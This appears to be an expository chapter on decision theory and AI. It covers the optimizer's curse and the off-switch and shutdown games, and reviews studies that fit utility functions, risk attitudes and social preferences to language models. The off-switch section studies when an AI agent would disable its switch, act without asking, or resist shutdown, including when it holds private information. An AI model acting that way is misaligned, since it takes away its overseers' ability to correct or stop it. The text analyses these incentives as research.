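### Why the best-looking option disappoints

A program that picks the option with the highest estimated utility is likely to pick one it has overestimated, even if its estimates are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives the example of three options whose true values are all zero. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the program overestimates the value of its choice by 0.85 on average. With 30 such options, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the overestimate is about two standard deviations.

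The problem shrinks when one option is clearly better, though more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after finding an error in their simulation. These are some of their results for three options whose true values are evenly spaced:

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment (corrected) | As first published | Chance of picking the best option |
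|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 98% |

The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior belief about what such options are usually worth. Suppose true values are normally distributed with mean m and variance τ², and an estimate v has error variance σ². The posterior mean is then

m + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)](v − m).

This pulls every estimate towards m, and pulls less reliable estimates further. If the program picks the option with the highest posterior mean, that option's true value will on average equal its posterior mean, because the posterior mean already accounts for the estimates.

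If all the estimates are equally reliable and have the same prior, combining them with the prior doesn't change their order, only the utility the program should expect. Otherwise it can change the choice. Suppose flights on a route usually have a utility of about 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The program estimates the direct flight at 0.70, with a standard error of 0.02, and a new airline's flight at 0.75, with a standard error of 0.1. The posterior means are about 0.70 and 0.675, so the program should buy the direct flight, even though its original estimate was lower.

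*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the correction works only if the prior is right. A designer can use a hierarchical Bayesian model to estimate the prior from the whole set of options. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler used this approach, as did a parallel paper a year later. A program that averages over utility functions makes the correction automatically, because the averages it acts on are posterior means.

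### Letting the person decide

An agent that assumes its own utility estimates are correct also has no reason to let anyone overrule it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what that utility is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Acting gives the person utility U, which the robot is uncertain about, and switching off gives 0.

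If the person knows U and chooses rationally, they allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Deferring to the person is therefore worth the expected value of max(U, 0). This is never less than the better of acting and switching off:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

This is the same inequality that makes free information valuable, since the robot learns from the person's decision whether U is positive. The robot strictly gains from deferring if it thinks U could be positive or negative.

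The booking program is in this position if the traveller can veto the direct ticket and get the connecting one instead. Here U is x − 0.6. Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9. The expected gain is then 0.1 if the program buys the direct ticket at once and 0.1125 if it lets the traveller decide. The difference, 0.0125, equals the value of asking whether x is above 0.6, because the traveller's decision reveals the answer.

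This argument needs a person who usually chooses well. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) includes a simple version in which the action is good with probability p and bad otherwise. Let a good action be worth g and a bad one −b, and suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. Deferring is better than acting at once when

(1 − p)(1 − e)b > peg.

The left side is the expected harm that correct vetoes prevent, and the right side is the expected benefit that mistaken vetoes lose. For the traveller, the same calculation gives 0.0125(1 − e) > 0.1125e, which fails if the traveller makes the wrong decision more than 10 percent of the time. In that case, the program does better to buy the direct ticket without asking.

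People make more mistakes when little is at stake, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person whose chance of allowing the action, π(U), rises smoothly with U. If the robot's beliefs about U are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|P(C),

where π′ is the slope of π and P(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of a person who is more likely to allow better actions. The second is what the robot would lose if it were overruled at random. A robot that is nearly certain has a tiny σ², so it will defer only to someone who almost never makes mistakes. That can be desirable. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

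A designer can't solve this problem just by making the robot less certain. In simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified deferred more readily but was less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. In the model, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. A robot with another source of information may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

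*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) found further exceptions. It drops the assumption that the robot has no private information, and shows that the robot may then avoid being switched off even by a perfectly rational person. Suppose the booking program has seen a forecast that raises the chance of a disruption from 0.5 to 0.8, and the traveller hasn't. The connecting flight is now worth only 0.36, so the direct flight is better for any x in the range. But the traveller, who still thinks the chance is 0.5, will veto the direct flight if x is below 0.6, so the program does better to buy it without asking. If the program can show the traveller the forecast first, it no longer has this reason not to ask.

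*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two more general reasons why an agent might not defer. The agent may not value learning, like the agents described earlier that would rather not know something before choosing. It may also doubt that deferring will teach it what the person really wants.

An agent with a fixed utility function doesn't have this reason to defer. Thornley (2024) proves three theorems in *The shutdown problem* suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* therefore adds a separate shutdown instruction to the game. It works like an emergency stop because the utility of obeying it doesn't depend on the task. Utilities that violate the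 continuity axiom can put obedience ahead of any benefit from the task, so a confident agent would have no reason to resist. But if obedience always comes first, the agent would also give up the whole task for the smallest increase in the chance of obeying.

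## Do language models choose as if they had a utility function?

A language model that judges inconsistently on a traveller's behalf might still make consistent choices of its own. To test this, researchers ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, try to assign each outcome a number that fits its answers, and check whether the numbers predict other answers. They usually do, but it is less clear what the numbers measure.

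### Fitting numbers to forced choices

Several recent studies use the method from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed models two short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. The order of the options can affect the answer, so they asked each question in both orders and counted how often the model chose each outcome.

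Models don't always repeat their answers, so a plain ranking can't account for every choice. A Thurstonian model allows for this by letting each outcome's utility vary randomly around a mean. On each occasion, the outcome with the higher utility wins. If the utilities of x and y are independent and normally distributed, with means μ(x) and μ(y) and variances σ²(x) and σ²(y), then

P(x wins) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

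where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If both variances are 1, x wins half the time when the means are equal, 76 percent of the time when its mean is higher by one, and 98 percent when it is higher by three. A computer finds the means and variances that make the observed choices most probable.

This doesn't require asking about every pair. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a version with all variances fixed at 1. Its 500 items form 124,750 pairs, but it needs only 12,500 comparisons because it picks new pairs based on earlier answers.

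If the fitted numbers correctly predict choices the researchers held back, the model has a fairly stable ranking of the outcomes. This doesn't show that it has a utility function, because none of the choices involved a lottery. The fitted means measure how reliably the model picks one outcome over another, which can differ from how much more it values that outcome.

Suppose a language model ranks the four flight outcomes as the traveller does. When two flights are equally punctual, it picks the cheaper one 98 percent of the time, because the comparison is easy. It picks expensive and on time over cheap and late only 76 percent of the time. With variances of 1, the fitted means are:

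| Outcome | Fitted mean | Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | Traveller's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and on time | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Expensive and on time | 4 | 0.57 | 0.7 |
| Cheap and late | 3 | 0.43 | 0.2 |
| Expensive and late | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging the rescaled means gives 0.71 for the connecting flight and 0.57 for the direct flight, so a program that treated the rescaled means as utilities would buy the connecting ticket. But a model that shared the traveller's attitude to risk could have given the same answers, and it would choose the direct flight.

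### Coherence and scale

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models on 500 outcomes. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, chose more decisively and had fewer cyclic preferences. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples of outcomes, but the largest models produced them in less than 1 percent. The Thurstonian model also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but this is doubtful because forced choices hide preferential gaps.

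To test whether the numbers are more than a ranking, Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries to the options, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each lottery's fitted value with the average value of its prizes. The difference was smaller in more capable models, even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, as when it compared a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election with victories by particular candidates. This is the right kind of test, but the trend doesn't establish that any model passes. When models supplied the probabilities, the correlation between MMLU scores and the size of the error was −0.68, so MMLU scores explain less than half of the variation in error.

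Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve a × ln(N) + b to the value a model places on saving N lives in each country, and concluded that GPT-4o would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life. This ratio depends heavily on how strongly the model's choices respond to the number of lives. Suppose that, with variances of 1, a model picks the larger of two groups from the same country only 60 percent of the time when one is twice the size of the other, and picks Japanese over American lives 79 percent of the time when the numbers are equal. These figures imply a ratio of about ten to one. If the model had the same bias but its choices responded more strongly to the number of lives, the ratio would be much lower.

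A single ranking may also be the wrong way to describe a model's preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues for describing each model with several rankings, based on choices about populations, half-lives, jokes and whom to sacrifice in an accident. If a model sometimes ranked tickets by fare and sometimes by delay, fitting a single ranking would make its choices look noisy.

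Choices also depend on circumstances. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose between a premium product and an ordinary one. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure instead of practical use. Some of this difference is reasonable, since a special treat is a different outcome from a routine purchase. It is harder to justify the 36 percent increase when the money came from a gift card instead of a checking account.

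### Does a preferred outcome make a model work harder?

If a model's ranking reflects goals, the model might do better work when good work would bring about an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman tested this on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first fitted a ranking for each model in each of four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and political policies. The rankings predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 percent in every case.

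The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition and promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Each task came in two versions, one promising an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and the other promising one from the bottom third. Three language models judged the 8,400 pairs of entries without seeing the promises. They saw each pair in both orders, and the majority decided.

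Zhou and Ackerman made three other comparisons to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges would notice. The table shows how often the first version in each comparison won, excluding ties. The last column counts the combinations of model and task in which that version won clearly more than half the time.

| Comparison | First version won | 95% interval | Clear wins |
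|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% | 0 of 28 |
| Plea for effort or no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% | 10 of 28 |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% | |

A plea for effort made incident reports about 66 words longer on average, while the promise of a high-ranked outcome added fewer than two words. The interval for the promise's effect includes small effects, but none close to the effect of the plea.

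Larger differences in fitted utility didn't lead to better work either. The models' entries were no better when the reward was saving 1,000 people than when the competition had no stated reward. This rules out the explanation that both outcomes were good enough to make the model do its best. The models were also capable of better work, because entries written with the plea for effort had easily beaten the baseline, while entries with high-ranked rewards did no better than it. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

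### Goals or only answers?

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of motivation. A defender of the utility reading can point out that an expected-utility maximiser works harder only if it expects the extra work to change what happens. A model that doesn't believe the sponsor, or thinks extra effort won't affect who wins, has no reason to try harder, whatever its utilities.

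The results for harmful causes count against this defence, because there the models' work did change with the promised consequence. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the models may have reacted to the wording alone, without believing that the sponsor would pay. An experiment that let the model see earlier promises being kept would test the defence better.

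The defender might also say that the models' real preferences concern their own conduct, such as answering the user's request in the usual way, and that these outweigh any interest in the prize. That may be true, but the defender would then be giving up the original claim. If the fitted utilities over lives and policies have no influence once a model is working on a task, they can't be used to predict what it will pursue.

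The rankings predict some other behaviour. A 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues, cited by Zhou and Ackerman, found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their pattern of refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 percent of the time.

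So a ranking is better evidence of what a model will choose or recommend than of what it will work for. Recommendations can do harm too. A booking program built on a model that favours one airline would buy too many of that airline's tickets, even if no promised reward could make the program search harder. Zhou and Ackerman are right that a model with an alarming ranking needn't have a motive to match, but the ranking still matters wherever the model makes the choice. They did not test the latest frontier models because of the cost.

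### Measuring attitudes to risk

To study models' attitudes to risk, Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six small open models choices between random money lotteries. They fitted a wide range of utility formulas to the choices, including constant relative risk aversion, a family that contains Bernoulli's logarithm. The best formula for each model predicted 94 and 83 percent of held-out choices for two models trained to follow instructions, and 70 and 75 percent for the same models before that training. For a model trained to reason step by step, the best formula predicted only 60 percent. Guessing would be right about half the time, so none of these formulas describes that model's choices well.

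Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent. They assumed a utility of x − βx² for a return of x, so an investment's expected utility is

μ − β(σ² + μ²).

A higher β means more aversion to risk. All twelve models had a positive β, ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. If one investment has an 8 percent return with a standard deviation of 10 and another has a 12 percent return with a standard deviation of 30, the formula favours the safer one when β is above about 0.0045. It therefore predicts that Ministral takes the safer investment and Qwen the riskier one.

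Universal risk aversion may partly result from this kind of question, in which the standard deviation is a familiar sign of risk. Consistent risk aversion requires a utility curve that is concave throughout, but Wang and colleagues found that the best-fitting curves for their lotteries often were not.

The estimates also depend on wording. Buchanan and Foster repeated the experiment with a compact list and with more neutral phrasing, and in a further test asked four models to explain their reasoning before answering. These are the values of β for those four:

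| Model | Original wording | Compact list | Neutral phrasing | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.00015 | 0.0058 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 0.0065 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 | 0.0097 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0039 |

Reformatting the question changed Llama's β by a factor of 60, while β differed by a factor of less than four across the twelve models under the original wording. In the example above, Llama would switch from the safer investment to the riskier one just because the options appeared as a list. Qwen's estimates changed much less.

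The models did well on the more basic tests. They always favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse in both respects. Eleven of the twelve ranked at least 95 percent of the tested triples consistently, and the twelfth, Claude 4.5 Haiku, did so for 86 percent.

The models did worse when the order or number of options changed. When offered two identical investments, nine of the models put more than 95 percent of the probability on one label on average. This bias is harmless when the options are identical, but it also affects close decisions. In the seven open models, position alone determined 14 percent of choices between higher return and lower risk, and 42 percent when the two investments were about equally good. Adding a third investment that was worse than both also changed the odds between the original two. This doesn't necessarily reverse a ranking,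 but it undermines the Thurstonian reading of those odds as a fixed distance between two utilities.

### Changing a model's attitude to risk

Prompts can push a model's attitude to risk in a given direction but don't set it precisely. Wang and colleagues gave their models a standard questionnaire on financial risk. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 with a neutral prompt, 44.6 when told to be aggressive and 15.9 when told to be cautious. But showing models up to 40 choices that followed a particular utility function did not make them follow it on new lotteries.

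Training on such choices worked much better. The more effective of two methods, direct preference optimisation, adjusts a model to make one answer more likely than another. After training with this method, the models' choices matched the target utility function on 85 to 98 percent of new lotteries. The effect was mostly confined to money. On a questionnaire that also covered health, ethics, recreation and social life, the trained models differed most in their answers about financial risk.

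Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) towards β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045, and measured 0.000087 and 0.00456 on new investments. Their standard errors imply that neither target lies within its 95 percent confidence interval, although they state that both do. The differences are too small to matter in practice. The training also penalised the model's preference for one label and removed almost all of it. A designer can therefore give a model a chosen attitude to risk for one kind of decision, but should measure it again before using the model for another kind.

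### Separating preferences from mistakes

An agent that plans badly can also make choices that don't match its preferences. Suppose that in each round, two players decide how many tokens to put into a common fund. Each token returns 0.4 to the player who contributes it and gives 0.8 to the other. The second player always copies what the first did in the previous round. By contributing a token, the first player loses 0.6 now but gains 0.8 in the next round. A selfish player who plans ahead will therefore contribute in every round except the last, while one who considers only the current round will never contribute. An observer who assumed that everyone considers only the current round would mistake the better planner for an altruist.

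*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates a model's preferences together with the limitations in its decision-making. The utility function has weights for the player's own money, the other player's money, inequality between them and the environment. Other parameters measure how much the model discounts later rounds, how often it considers only the current round, how closely it follows its estimated values, whether it tends to repeat its last action, and how often it chooses at random.

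They applied this to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games: one with a common fund like this one, one in which players contribute to avoid a shared loss, and one in which they draw on a shared resource. They also gave the models 15 standard or purpose-built tests of preferences, such as dividing money between themselves and someone else.

In the tests, all three models gave about equal weight to their own money and the other player's, but in every game the estimated weight on the other player's money was close to zero. The models also gave the environment less weight in the games than in the tests. In the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models still earned more for themselves than the tests predicted, so bad planning can't explain the difference.

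The results were more consistent across games. Abels and colleagues gave the models written personas with known priorities, such as caring only about the environment, and fitted the parameters to their choices in one game. The same parameters usually predicted choices in another game at least as accurately as assuming that the model pursued its assigned priorities perfectly. This supports a limited version of the claim that models choose as if they had a utility function, in which one set of weights describes a model across similar situations but not across every way of asking.

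The personas set the models' broad priorities but not their exact weights. Whether the persona assigned money a weight of one third or one half, the average weight estimated from the games was nearly the same, at 0.47 and 0.48 respectively. Models told to care only about the environment gave it a weight of 0.98 in the game about avoiding a loss, but only 0.42 in the game about a shared resource.

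Estimating preferences and limitations together predicted new choices better than assuming perfect planning. But Abels and colleagues acknowledge that different combinations of the two can explain the same choices, since a low contribution may come from selfishness, short-sightedness or heavy discounting. They also told the model exactly how its partner would behave. With an unfamiliar partner, a wrong guess about the partner's next move could also be mistaken for a preference.
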